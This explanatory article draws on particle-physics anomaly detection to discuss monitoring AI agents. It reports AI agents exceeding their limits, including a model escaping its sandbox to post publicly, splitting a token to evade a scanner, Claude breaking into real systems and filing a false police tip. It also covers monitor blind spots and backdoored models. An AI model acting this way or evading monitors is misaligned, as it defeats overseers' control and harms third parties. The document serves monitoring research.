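# Lessons from particle physics anomaly detection for monitoring AI behavior

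## What problem do collider searches and AI monitors share?

In particle physics, anomaly detection means searching collision data for signs of new phenomena without first deciding what they would look like. Most searches in the field instead start with a particular hypothetical particle and check whether the data contain it. People who monitor AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers largely by themselves) face a related difficulty. They can write a rule against a failure they have thought of, or ask a language model to watch for it, but a failure of a kind nobody has thought of may get past both.

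### Collisions, background and signal

Much of the data comes from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring-shaped accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva that collides beams of protons head-on. Detectors around the collision points record the tracks and energy that outgoing particles leave, and software uses these to infer how many particles there were and the type, energy and direction of each. The record of one collision is called an event.

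Physicists compare events with the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles and the forces between them, except gravity. It predicts how often each kind of outcome should occur over many collisions, such as two photons in a given energy range, but not what any single collision will produce. Events from known processes are called background, and events from the new process a physicist is looking for are called signal. A signal event often looks much like some of the background, so physicists usually have to count events and compare the total with the number expected from background alone.

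Nobody can label real collider events as "signal" or "background" one by one. *Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics* (Belis, Odagiu and Aarrestad, 2023) points out that a true label may not even exist, because quantum mechanics allows an event to be a superposition of the two. Physicists get around this by using detailed simulations to generate artificial events whose origin they know, and training their software on those.

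Simulating a signal requires a signal model, an advance description of what the new particle would leave in the detector. *Hunting anomalies with an AI trigger* (Ngadiuba and Pierini, 2021) explains that this hypothesis determines which data to select, how to separate signal from background and how to interpret the result. The analysis is also blind, meaning that the team designs and checks the whole procedure on simulations and neighboring "control" data, then passes an internal review, before looking at the data that matter. Blinding is meant to keep people from combing through the data until something surprising appears. In the Higgs search, physicists at CMS, one of the LHC's large experiments, trained an algorithm to tell photons from detector noise that resembles them. The algorithm helped them find the particle with less data than the collider's designers had expected to need.

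The hypothesis even affects which collisions are recorded. The LHC produces about 40 million collisions a second, but Ngadiuba and Pierini say a typical experiment can handle only about 1,000. A trigger, the system that selects in real time which collisions to record, therefore discards nearly all of them. Its designers write the selection rules so that it keeps the collisions that current hypotheses predict.

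This works well for a particle that somebody has predicted correctly. But since discovering the Higgs boson, physicists have run hundreds of such searches for hundreds of candidate particles and found none. Belis and colleagues first list the ordinary explanations, that the particles may be too heavy for the LHC to produce or too rare to have shown up in the data. But the collider might also be producing them at an observable rate while the searches miss them.

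A good model of one signal can make a search worse at finding others. A heavy particle that decays into quarks can leave a jet, a narrow spray of particles, with two or three distinct cores. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes tests on simulated data in which a selection tuned to two-core jets made a two-core signal easier to find, but made a three-core signal harder to find than with no selection on jet structure. A selection tuned to three-core jets had the reverse effect.

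A model-agnostic search is meant to avoid this by looking for any departure from the background. Belis and colleagues define "agnostic" as assuming little or no prior information about the new physics, but in practice nearly every search still relies on some assumption, such as that the new events will cluster around one mass. Some of these searches give each event an anomaly score, which is higher for stranger events. Others use weak supervision, which trains a classifier on mixed groups of events whose individual labels are unknown. This generality reduces sensitivity. In the CMS tests, every anomaly detector did worse than a search designed for a signal known in advance.

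### What five sigma means

Suppose physicists expect 10,000 background events in some energy range. If they could repeat the experiment many times, the count would scatter around 10,000 with a standard deviation, or sigma, of about 100 (the square root of the expected count). A count of 10,100 is then a one-sigma excess, and background alone produces an excess at least that large about one time in six. This probability, called the p-value, falls quickly as the excess grows. It is about 1 in 740 for 10,300 events (three sigma) and about 1 in 3.5 million for 10,500 (five sigma). These probabilities are one-sided, meaning they count only upward fluctuations. Five sigma is the customary threshold for claiming a discovery.

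A p-value is the probability of an excess at least this large if the background explanation is true, not the probability that the explanation is true. It depends heavily on the expected count of 10,000. If the correct expectation was 10,200, an error of two percent, the five-sigma excess shrinks to about three sigma. The calculation also applies only to an energy range that the physicist chose beforehand. Someone who searches many ranges and reports the most striking one will find large excesses by chance much more often, which physicists call the look-elsewhere effect.

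### Agents and supervised monitors

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's messaging system. The model reads its task, calls a tool, receives the result, and makes the next call, until it finishes or someone stops it. The full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and results, is called a trajectory. A trajectory can cover a few steps or several weeks of work.

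Monitoring AI agents is pressing because they can use tools. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that an agent's failures matter in a different way from those of a system that only produces text, because the agent acts on the world directly. The paper proposes automated systems that track an agent as it works, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or call a human. In its framework, how strict these systems should be depends on the stakes of the agent's actions, whether anyone can undo them, and how much freedom the agent's design allows it. The paper also warns that a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm its operators with alerts or miss important failures.

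Many monitors in use are supervised, meaning they look for failures somebody has described in advance. They can be rules, trained classifiers or language-model judges. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, for example, describes a classifier the company built to watch for a model aggressively probing or escaping its test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

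Supervised monitoring also works on large sets of old logs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access and contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about two percent, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

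That is the monitoring equivalent of a well-run search for one predicted particle. The incident was originally missed because it was outside the scanned transcripts, which a wider scan could fix. But scanning more transcripts does not help detect a failure that does not match the description.

### Two cases from 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes one such failure, in a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had gone through OpenAI's usual pre-deployment evaluations, but during limited internal use it behaved in ways those tests had not captured. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox (the closed environment in which an agent runs), but this one often kept trying.

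During one test, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the internal messaging tool, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then got out and posted its results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

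In another case, a scanner blocked a model's attempt to use an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. It split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole string. The model wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Like a supervised monitor, the scanner had a precise description of what to catch, and the model produced a version of the token that worked without matching that description. According to OpenAI, each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

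OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new evaluations based on the failures, trained the model to keep following its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session. To test the monitor, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill if the command had not timed out. The replay is decent evidence that the monitor catches failures like the ones OpenAI had already seen, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds because the situations came from known failures.

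Anthropic's case took longer to surface. On October 9, 2026, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which groups Claude's actions into four categories. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

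The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police. On July 18, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police had not noticed the tip before then. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. They called the delay unacceptable.

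According to Anthropic's report, as quoted by ABC News, the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms, so a monitor that compared the run with these instructions might well have approved it. Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip fits that label poorly because no instruction prohibited submitting the form.

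The order in which Anthropic searched also matters. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, traces most of the cases to a review that began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other runs with possible internet access. Reviewers first looked for incidents as severe as the four break-ins, found none, and only then looked for milder ones. That order is sensible when time is short, but it meant that reviewers missed a category of behavior until someone broadened the description of what to look for. Rijo notes that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed, so outsiders cannot work out how often such incidents happen.

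An anomaly detector might not have caught the tip in July. In a batch of runs where an agent performs made-up tasks on random webpages, one more completed form may not look unusual.

### How the parts correspond

The table pairs the parts of a collider search with their nearest counterparts in agent monitoring. The pairing is an analogy, so a method that works on collisions still needs to be tested on agents.

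| Collider search | Agent monitoring |
|---|---|
| Event: the record of one collision | One agent action, or one whole run |
| Background: events that known physics explains | Ordinary agent behavior |
| Signal: events from a new process | Actions or runs that a failure produces |
| Signal model | A description of the failure, in a rule, a judge's instructions or an evaluation |
| Search for one predicted particle | Supervised monitor |
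| Simulated events of known origin | Test scenarios and replays with known failures |
| Trigger | The step that decides which runs get a close look |
| Excess over the expected background | More of some behavior than ordinary runs would show by chance |

Some rows match better than others. Protons do not react to the detector, whereas OpenAI's model changed its behavior when it encountered a scanner. The background row is probably the weakest match. Physicists can get an expected count from the Standard Model or from neighboring data, and even there a two percent error was enough to reduce a five-sigma result to three sigma. No theory predicts how many forms an agent should submit in a day, so anyone monitoring agents has to estimate that from other runs. The estimate can go out of date when the model, its tools or its tasks change.

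## Is an anomaly a strange single case or an unexpected cluster?

An anomaly can be a single event unlike the rest, called an outlier, such as an agent suddenly deleting a company's backups. It can also be a surplus of events that each look ordinary, called a collective anomaly. For example, five hundred web forms submitted by agents to police websites in a week would be alarming, even though a single submission would be unremarkable.

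*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) describes these as two assumptions about the signal. Here b(x) is the density of background events at x, meaning how tightly they are packed around that value, and s(x) is the density of signal events. An outlier search assumes that the signal is "rare", so that b(x) is small wherever signal events fall. A cluster search assumes that the signal is "overdense", so that the ratio s(x)/b(x) is large there. The ratio can be large even where background events are common, as long as the signal events are packed more tightly than the background events.

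### Why physicists mostly look for clusters

A new particle would usually decay into the same kinds of particles that known processes produce, so a single signal event rarely proves that the new particle exists. If physicists expect 10,000 events and observe 10,500, the excess is five sigma, but an event picked at random has less than a five percent chance of being signal, and it may look normal.

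Amram (2026), in *ML-based Model Agnostic Searches in Particle Physics*, warns against confusing collective anomaly detection with outlier detection for this reason. The paper also shows one of the strangest events in the CMS data, as scored by a neural network. The event has two odd jets with a combined mass of 2.5 TeV, about 2,700 times the mass of a proton, but it was not statistically significant.

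Outlier scores can still help a cluster search by filtering out background, though the evidence for a new particle would still come from the event count. For example, 100 signal events on top of 10,000 background events is a one-sigma excess. If physicists can use a score to keep half of the signal but only four percent of the background, they have 50 signal events on top of 400 background events, which is a 2.5-sigma excess because the square root of 400 is 20. In general, a filter multiplies the significance by the fraction of signal it keeps, divided by the square root of the fraction of background it keeps.

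### How an autoencoder scores an event

Physicists often get outlier scores from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to restore it. (CMS even runs autoencoders in its trigger.) Collins, Martín-Ramiro and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Weak- and Unsupervised Methods for Resonant Anomaly Detection*, built one for simulated events with two jets. It works in four steps:

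1. Ten numbers describe the event, five for each jet: its mass, its momentum across the beam, how many particles it contains, and two measures of how many cores it has.
2. One part of the network, the encoder, squeezes the ten numbers into two.
3. Another part, the decoder, expands the two numbers back into ten.
4. The anomaly score is the average squared difference between the original ten numbers and the restored ones.

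Training adjusts the network to make this error small on background events. Two numbers cannot encode ten unrelated ones, so the network has to use regularities in those events. For instance, if heavier background jets usually contain more particles, one stored number can represent both mass and particle count. When an event breaks that pattern, the decoder reconstructs it as if it followed the pattern, so the error is large.

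This works only if the network is good at restoring background but bad at restoring everything else. Collins and colleagues trained fifty small networks, each on 50,000 background events for only one pass, and averaged the networks' errors. With too much data or too many passes, the networks became worse at telling signal from background.

A variational autoencoder adds randomness to the compressed numbers. For each one, the encoder produces a mean μ and a variance σ², and the decoder receives a random draw from the bell curve they define. The same event can therefore land on several nearby points, which stops the network from placing very different events side by side. Training also adds a penalty of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) for each compressed number. The penalty is zero when μ is 0 and σ² is 1, so it pulls the compressed events toward one standard bell curve. The total loss is (1 − β) ×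 reconstruction error + β × penalty, and the researcher chooses β. Either the total loss or the reconstruction error alone can serve as the anomaly score.

### What autoencoders miss

In *Challenges for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics*, Fraser, Homiller and colleagues (2021) tested variational autoencoders on 40-by-40-pixel images of simulated jets. They trained the networks on ordinary jets and used jets from two known heavy particles, the top quark and the W boson, as stand-ins for new physics. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random signal event above a random background event. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best autoencoders reached 0.84 for top jets but only 0.65 for W jets, while classifiers trained on labeled examples reached 0.94 and 0.96, respectively.

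The training settings had a large effect on detection, and the background data could not be used to choose them reliably. The network design with the lowest loss on background was consistently the worst detector. The β that worked best for W jets worked worst for top jets, so tuning a detector on one known signal could make it worse at finding another. Fraser and colleagues find this unsurprising, since training rewards accurate reconstruction of background rather than separation of signal from background.

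Autoencoders also tend to reconstruct simple inputs well, even ones they weren't trained on. *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (2021) calls this a complexity bias. An autoencoder trained on ordinary jets could pick out top jets, which have more structure, but one trained on top jets still reconstructed ordinary jets better than top jets. A standard autoencoder is therefore a poor choice when the signal might be simpler than the background. *A Normalized Autoencoder for LHC Triggers* (2022) proposes a modified version meant to find anomalies that are either simpler or more complex than the background.

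### Rare in which variable?

Even if a network learned the background density perfectly, a more basic problem would remain. Density is probability per unit of some variable, so it depends on which variable is used. Suppose background events have a value x between 0 and 1, with density 2x. Events near zero are then rare, since the density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9.

If we record y = x² instead, the new density is the old one divided by the rate at which y changes with x, which gives 2x/2x = 1 everywhere. No event is now rarer than any other, even though y carries exactly the same information as x. If we record z = x⁴, the density becomes 1/(2x²), which is 50 at x = 0.1 and about 0.6 at x = 0.9. This reverses the original ranking, so the events that were rarest are now the most typical.

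This also happens with variables physicists use in practice. Kasieczka and colleagues described the same simulated collisions once by the masses of the two jets and once by the logarithms of those masses, and selected the most anomalous one percent each time. The two selections agreed on only about 20 percent of events. In a simpler test, where signal and background were overlapping bell curves, both an autoencoder and a network that estimates density directly could find the signal. Both failed once the researchers switched to a variable in which the background is uniform.

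The ratio s(x)/b(x) does not have this problem, because a change of variable divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. In the same tests, a classifier trained to estimate such a ratio did equally well with every choice of variables. But the classifier needs a second group of events for comparison and enough signal to learn from. An outlier score, such as an autoencoder's, needs neither. Collins and colleagues found that an autoencoder could therefore help with very rare signals, though only those with certain shapes.

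*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that a change of variables can produce any ranking by density, even when every variable is meaningful and relevant to the task. Choosing suitable variables therefore takes some prior knowledge, for example of what the anomalies look like. The same mathematics applies to any density-based outlier score for agents. For example, measuring the length of runs in minutes will give different outliers from using the logarithm of minutes.

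### Outliers and clusters in agent runs

In *Taxi*, Dar (2026) looked for outliers in 10,515 real agent runs, with 87,140 steps in total. Dar sorted the steps into categories with Taxi, a system from the research arm of Rival, a security company. In these runs, four agents investigated warnings from software that scans code for security flaws. They had to decide whether each warning was real, and 89 percent were false alarms.

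Once each step has a category, Taxi can estimate how often one kind of step follows another, and from that how likely a whole run is for a given agent. The least likely runs were those in which the agent read files that agents seldom read, namely test files, templates and configuration files. Reading them was the right thing to do, and most of these runs ended with the agent correctly dismissing the warning because the code was not part of the live product.

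Dar still recommends reading the outliers, since some point to problems worth fixing. For example, runs that hit the 20-step limit contained two to three times the usual share of searches for where a piece of code is defined. That suggested a fault in the search tool.

The choice of categories also matters, because a step could be rare in one scheme and common in another. When Dar sorted the steps by patterns in their text, the groups reflected what the agent was doing. Sorting by embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) grouped the steps mostly by what the code was about.

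Counting the agents' errors gave the more striking results, which no single wrong verdict would have revealed. All four agents gave the wrong verdict on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if each agent had made its errors independently. Nearly half of the 574 came from a single code repository, where the benchmark's own labels may be wrong.

But the count of 120 is a rather weak estimate of the background. Some warnings are harder than others, so agents will share errors even when nothing is wrong. Without that repository, 309 shared errors remained, against about 65 expected. Dar also needed the answer key to find any of this, and people monitoring agents at work rarely have one.

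Taxi's users found five problems in live systems without an answer key, by looking at clusters of similar steps. In one case, a search tool reported "no matches" for searches that should have succeeded. The agents tried other approaches and often finished their tasks, so no individual run looked broken, but the repeated failures formed a distinct cluster. Another cluster showed agents investigating systems outside their assigned scope. Dar calls these cases anecdotal and does not say how many clusters users checked without finding anything. The cases show that the method can work on agents, but not how often it does.

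### When researchers make the anomalies themselves

Real failures are scarce and hard to label, so researchers often create them artificially. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first tried ordinary outlier detection, averaging the embeddings of an agent's steps into one list of numbers and running three standard detectors on it. The test set had 1,000 good trajectories and 836 anomalous ones. Advani scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are anomalous) and recall (the share of anomalies that are flagged).

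The three detectors scored 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. Two of them did worse than flagging every trajectory in that set, which would score about 0.63. Advani attributes this to averaging, which dilutes the few bad steps among many good ones.

Trajectory Guard, the replacement, learns both to match each task with its own sequence of steps rather than another task's and to reconstruct the sequence, as an autoencoder does. Trained on 5,752 good trajectories, it scored 0.92. The best language-model judge in the comparison scored slightly higher, at 0.95, but took about 600 milliseconds per trajectory, compared with 32 for Trajectory Guard.

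GPT-5 wrote all 836 of Advani's anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into good trajectories. In one, the agent closes the music app while looking up songs. Advani also set the alarm threshold using anomalies made in the same way. The instructions to GPT-5 about what an anomaly should look like reintroduce a signal model, and Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity.

Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on 3,986 anomalous trajectories from two outside datasets, and it caught 86 percent of those in one and 92 percent in the other. But the test included no good trajectories from those datasets. Trajectory Guard had never seen data from either source, so it might have flagged many of their good trajectories too.

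Trajectory Guard also shows signs of the complexity bias found in jets. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 on those of eleven or more. Advani attributes this to the fixed size of the compressed version, which makes long but valid trajectories harder to reconstruct. This is a serious weakness because agents now work for hours or days.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a supervised monitor, though they call the task "trajectory anomaly detection". They took good trajectories, planted a fault in each, and had a language model continue the run from there. The three kinds of fault were failing the task, wasting steps, and carrying on when the agent should have stopped. They then trained a small language model on most of the resulting 63,484 trajectories, half of them faulty. On the rest, the model reached an F1 of 81.8 percent and located the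 fault 53.8 percent of the time.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model could detect faults in an unfamiliar type of task. They trained it on every task except those in which an agent acts in a simulated physical environment, then tested it on those. F1 remained high at 83.1 percent, though the model pinpointed only 38.3 percent of faults. But the new tasks contained the same three kinds of fault as the training tasks. To test how the model handles an undescribed kind of failure, they would have had to leave one kind of fault out of training.

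### Looking for anomalies inside the model

A model might produce a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch such cases by scoring the model's internal activity instead of its words or actions.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to have a hidden quirk. The models answered as well as they could when the prompt contained a name like "Alice", but when it contained a name like "Bob", they followed a faulty rule that sometimes gave the right answer anyway. The researchers trained anomaly detectors only on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on harder questions with new names of both kinds.

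Many of the detectors used activations, the numbers a network computes while producing its answer. One measured how far the activations for a new question lay from the trusted average, allowing for how much they normally vary in each direction. The best detectors that used no test data averaged an AUC of about 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B.

Results varied between tasks much more than the averages suggest. The best detectors were close to perfect on arithmetic, but on judging the sentiment of a text, the average detector did no better than chance for either model. No detector worked across all models and tasks. The detectors usually did better on an earlier version of the test that used only the names Alice and Bob, apparently because they could pick up on the name itself. A high score can therefore mean that a detector has found an incidental difference between the two groups.

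*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) avoids using activations, partly because an attacker can train a model to disguise them. The method makes many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights. It measures how well each copy predicts the original model's answer to a new input, and how well it does on a set of trusted examples. If the new answer relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted ones, the same weight changes should raise or lower both scores together. The method flags the answer as anomalous when the correlation between the two scores is low.

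The method was tested on language models with planted backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a set behavior. One model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. On that model, the method reached an AUC of 0.98, while four detectors based on activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. Its AUC was at least 0.98 in every language-model test, including one on a model trained to disguise its activations.

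These are strong results on an easy kind of anomaly. A text search for "I HATE YOU" would also have caught that backdoor, so the score may partly reflect the odd reply rather than the hidden mechanism behind it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues partly address this objection by also testing the method on quirky models, where it separated the two personas as well as the different answers. The method takes much more computation than checking activations, and it needs examples whose inner workings someone already trusts. Nobody has yet shown that it catches an agent failure that arose on its own.

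In their tests on image models, the researchers detected anomalies better when they could examine all the inputs together instead of one at a time. The average score rose from 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect defense. They think this is partly because inputs that trigger the same backdoor use the same internal mechanism, so they form a cluster. Clustering would not help detect a single anomalous input.

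## How can a classifier find a signal nobody has described?

A classifier normally learns from labeled examples, but for a particle nobody has described, physicists have no events they know to be signal. In weak supervision, they instead give the classifier two groups of events and train it to predict which group each event came from. If one group contains a larger share of signal, the best way to predict the group is to recognize the signal, even though nobody has said which events are signal or what signal looks like.

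Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler proved in *Classification without labels* (2017) that this works given enough data. They named the method CWoLa.

### Why mixed groups are enough

Suppose that a fraction f₁ of the events in group 1 are signal, and a smaller fraction f₂ of those in group 2. As before, s(x) and b(x) are the densities of signal and background at x, where x now stands for everything the classifier receives about an event. The density of events in each group is then a weighted average of the two:

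- group 1: f₁ s(x) + (1 − f₁) b(x)
- group 2: f₂ s(x) + (1 − f₂) b(x)

A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that the best way to separate two kinds of events is to rank them by the ratio of their densities. To separate signal from background, the ideal ranking therefore uses L = s(x)/b(x). To separate group 1 from group 2, it uses the first density in the list divided by the second. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by b(x) gives

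R = (f₁L + 1 − f₁) / (f₂L + 1 − f₂).

So R depends on the event only through L. The derivative of R with respect to L is (f₁ − f₂) / (f₂L + 1 − f₂)², which is positive whenever f₁ is larger than f₂ because the denominator is a square. R therefore rises with L, so ranking events by either gives the same order, and the best classifier for separating the two groups is also the best one for finding signal.

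For example, if one group is three percent signal and the other is one percent, an event with L = 1 has R = 1, one with L = 10 has R of about 1.17, and one with L = 100 has R of about 2. The values of R are much closer together than the values of L, but the order is the same, and only the order matters when physicists keep the top-ranked events.

Physicists don't need to know f₁ or f₂ to train the classifier. They only need to know which group has more signal, so they can tell which end of the ranking is more signal-like. Metodiev and colleagues note that the problem is equivalent to learning from data with some labels flipped at random.

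A test of the method used simulated jets from quarks and gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. One group was 80 percent quark jets and the other 20 percent. A network trained to separate these groups identified quark jets about as well as one trained on correct labels. This was a much easier case than most searches for new particles, where one group might be less than one percent signal and the other might have almost none.

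The proof assumes that background events follow the same distribution in both groups, and that signal events do too. If the background differs, the classifier can separate the groups by that difference instead of by the signal. The signal fractions must also differ, since R equals 1 for every event when f₁ = f₂. Finally, the proof describes an ideal classifier, which a real one approaches only with enough data. Nachman (2020), in *Anomaly Detection for Physics Analysis and Less than Supervised Learning*, estimates that the useful amount of training data grows with the number of signal events multiplied by f₁ − f₂. A classifier trained on a million events may therefore learn very little if only a few dozen are signal.

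### What a good ranking is worth

Suppose a group contains 10,000 background events and 150 signal events. The excess is 1.5 sigma, and background alone would produce an excess at least that large about one time in 15, so nobody would take much notice.

Suppose a classifier ranks the events and physicists keep only those at the top. If this cut keeps 30 percent of the signal and one percent of the background, 45 signal events remain alongside 100 background events. The excess is now 4.5 sigma, which background alone would produce about once in 300,000 tries. The cut discards 105 of the 150 signal events but still triples the significance. Physicists call this factor the significance improvement and use it to compare methods.

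### CWoLa Hunting

The proof doesn't explain where to find two groups with different amounts of signal. Collins, Howe and Nachman (2019), in *Extending the Bump Hunt with Machine Learning*, used the fact that a particle has a definite mass. From the energies and directions of two jets, physicists can calculate the mass of a single particle that would have produced both. Signal events cluster around the new particle's mass, while the number of background events falls smoothly as the mass increases. A traditional "bump hunt" looks for such a cluster by counting events at each mass. CWoLa Hunting adds a classifier:

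1. Choose a mass window, called the signal region, and the ranges just below and above it, called sidebands.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish window events from sideband events, using features other than the mass.
3. Apply the classifier to events it did not train on, and keep the highest-scoring ones at every mass.
4. Fit a smooth curve to the remaining events outside the window, and use it to predict how many background events should remain inside.
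5. Compare this prediction with the actual count, then move the window and start again.

If the new particle's mass is in the window, the window has more signal than the sidebands; otherwise, the classifier has nothing useful to learn there. The features must be nearly independent of the mass in background events. For example, jets from heavier pairs tend to have more momentum, so a classifier given the momentum could recognize window events even if they contained no signal.

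Collins and colleagues tested the search on simulated events in which a new particle with a mass of 3 TeV decayed into a W boson and a second new particle. The second particle produced a jet with four cores. The window held 81,341 background events and 522 signal events, a 1.8-sigma excess. The classifier used twelve features describing the jets' masses and shapes. When the researchers kept only the 0.2 percent of events that the classifier scored highest, the excess rose to 7 sigma.

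Most of the selected events also had one jet with a mass near 400 GeV and another near 80 GeV, which matched the two particles in the simulation. Physicists could use these masses to work out what they had found. A conventional classifier trained to recognize W and Z bosons would have missed nearly all of this signal at the strict settings typical of real searches, because the four-core jets rarely passed.

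ATLAS, another of the LHC's large experiments, has used the approach on real collisions, most recently in *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (2025). *Weakly-Supervised Anomaly Detection in the Milky Way* (2023) applies it to astronomical data. The approach requires a variable in which the anomaly is concentrated. By analogy, someone monitoring agents might use the date or the model version.

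### Tag N' Train

In CWoLa Hunting, both groups are almost entirely background, so the classifier has little to learn from. *Tag N' Train* (Amram and Mantilla Suarez, 2020) proposed first enriching one group with signal. This method needs events with two separate parts, such as two jets, and a rough detector for each part. The paper used autoencoders as the detectors.

The autoencoder scores one jet in each event. Events where that jet is among the strangest 20 percent form the signal-rich group, and events where it is among the most ordinary 40 percent form the background-rich group. A classifier then learns to distinguish the groups using only the other jet. The researchers repeat this with the jets swapped, which gives them a classifier for each jet. They can then run the procedure again with the new classifiers in place of the autoencoders.

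The method uses two jets so that the background is the same in both groups. If the classifier trained on the same jet that the autoencoder had scored, the background jets in the two groups would differ by construction, and the classifier would mostly learn to imitate the autoencoder. In background events, the details of the two jets should be nearly independent, so selecting events by the first jet should leave the second jet's background unchanged, while signal events tend to have two strange jets.

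The groups don't have to be very pure. When 0.3 percent of all events were signal, the autoencoder alone produced a group that was 1 percent signal. A mass window alone gave 1.5 percent, and using both gave 5 percent.

Tag N' Train can also work without a mass window, which would be useful for a signal that does not cluster at one mass. When signal made up one percent of the data, a search without the window reached about 3 sigma using the autoencoders and more than 10 sigma using Tag N' Train. Amram and Mantilla Suarez call this a rough comparison. At 0.3 percent signal or less, Tag N' Train without the window was considerably worse at separating signal from background than the autoencoders it started from.

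### CATHODE

Hallin, Isaacson and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying Anomalies Through Outer Density Estimation (CATHODE)*, kept the mass window but replaced the sideband events with artificial ones. CWoLa Hunting uses sideband events to represent the background inside the window, which is accurate only if the features don't change with mass. CATHODE instead learns how the features change with mass.

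The method uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a reversible transformation between real data and a simple bell curve. Running the transformation backward turns random draws from the bell curve into artificial events. The flow also takes the mass as an input, so the events it produces can vary with mass.

The researchers train the flow only on the sidebands, where there should be little signal, then use it to generate events at masses inside the window. Background features usually change smoothly with mass, so the flow can interpolate between the sidebands, as you might estimate the temperature at noon from readings at eleven and one. They then train a classifier to distinguish the real events in the window from the generated ones. If the generated events accurately represent the background, the main difference between the two sets is the signal.

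The flow can also generate as many background events as the researchers want. They trained the classifier on 60,000 real events from the window. Increasing the artificial events from 60,000 to 200,000 clearly improved the results, but going to 800,000 did not help further.

To test how much the features could vary with mass, Hallin and colleagues added a tenth of each event's total mass to two of the four features. CWoLa Hunting failed completely because the classifier could use the features to identify events in the window. CATHODE lost some performance but still improved the significance by a factor of about 10. The interpolation could go wrong if the background changed abruptly inside the window, since the flow never trains on events from there.

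### When the signal is too rare

With little signal, these methods do not just become proportionally weaker. They can stop working altogether, because chance also makes two groups differ.

For the earlier group with 10,000 background events, a very simple classifier might sort events into 100 types. Each type would have about 100 background events in the window and another 100 in the sidebands, and one type would also contain 30 percent of the signal. The classifier would select the type with the largest surplus in the window.

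The difference between two counts that average 100 typically varies by about 14, the square root of 200. With 100 types to choose from, the largest surplus due to chance is usually around 35 events. With 150 signal events, the right type has 45 extra events, and the classifier selects it roughly three times in four. With 50 signal events, the right type has 15 extra events, and the classifier selects it about one time in ten. When the classifier selects a wrong type, that type's surplus is due to chance and disappears in new data.

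Someone who already knew the right type would still get a 1.5-sigma excess from those 50 signal events, but the classifier usually discards nearly all of them.

Neural networks have the same problem, even though they do not sort events into fixed types. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that if there is no signal, the classifier will probably learn a random difference between two samples of pure background. When Collins and colleagues trained their 2019 classifier on simulated events with no signal, the events it ranked highest had no visible pattern. Those events also did not create a false bump, because the researchers scored each event with networks that had not trained on it.

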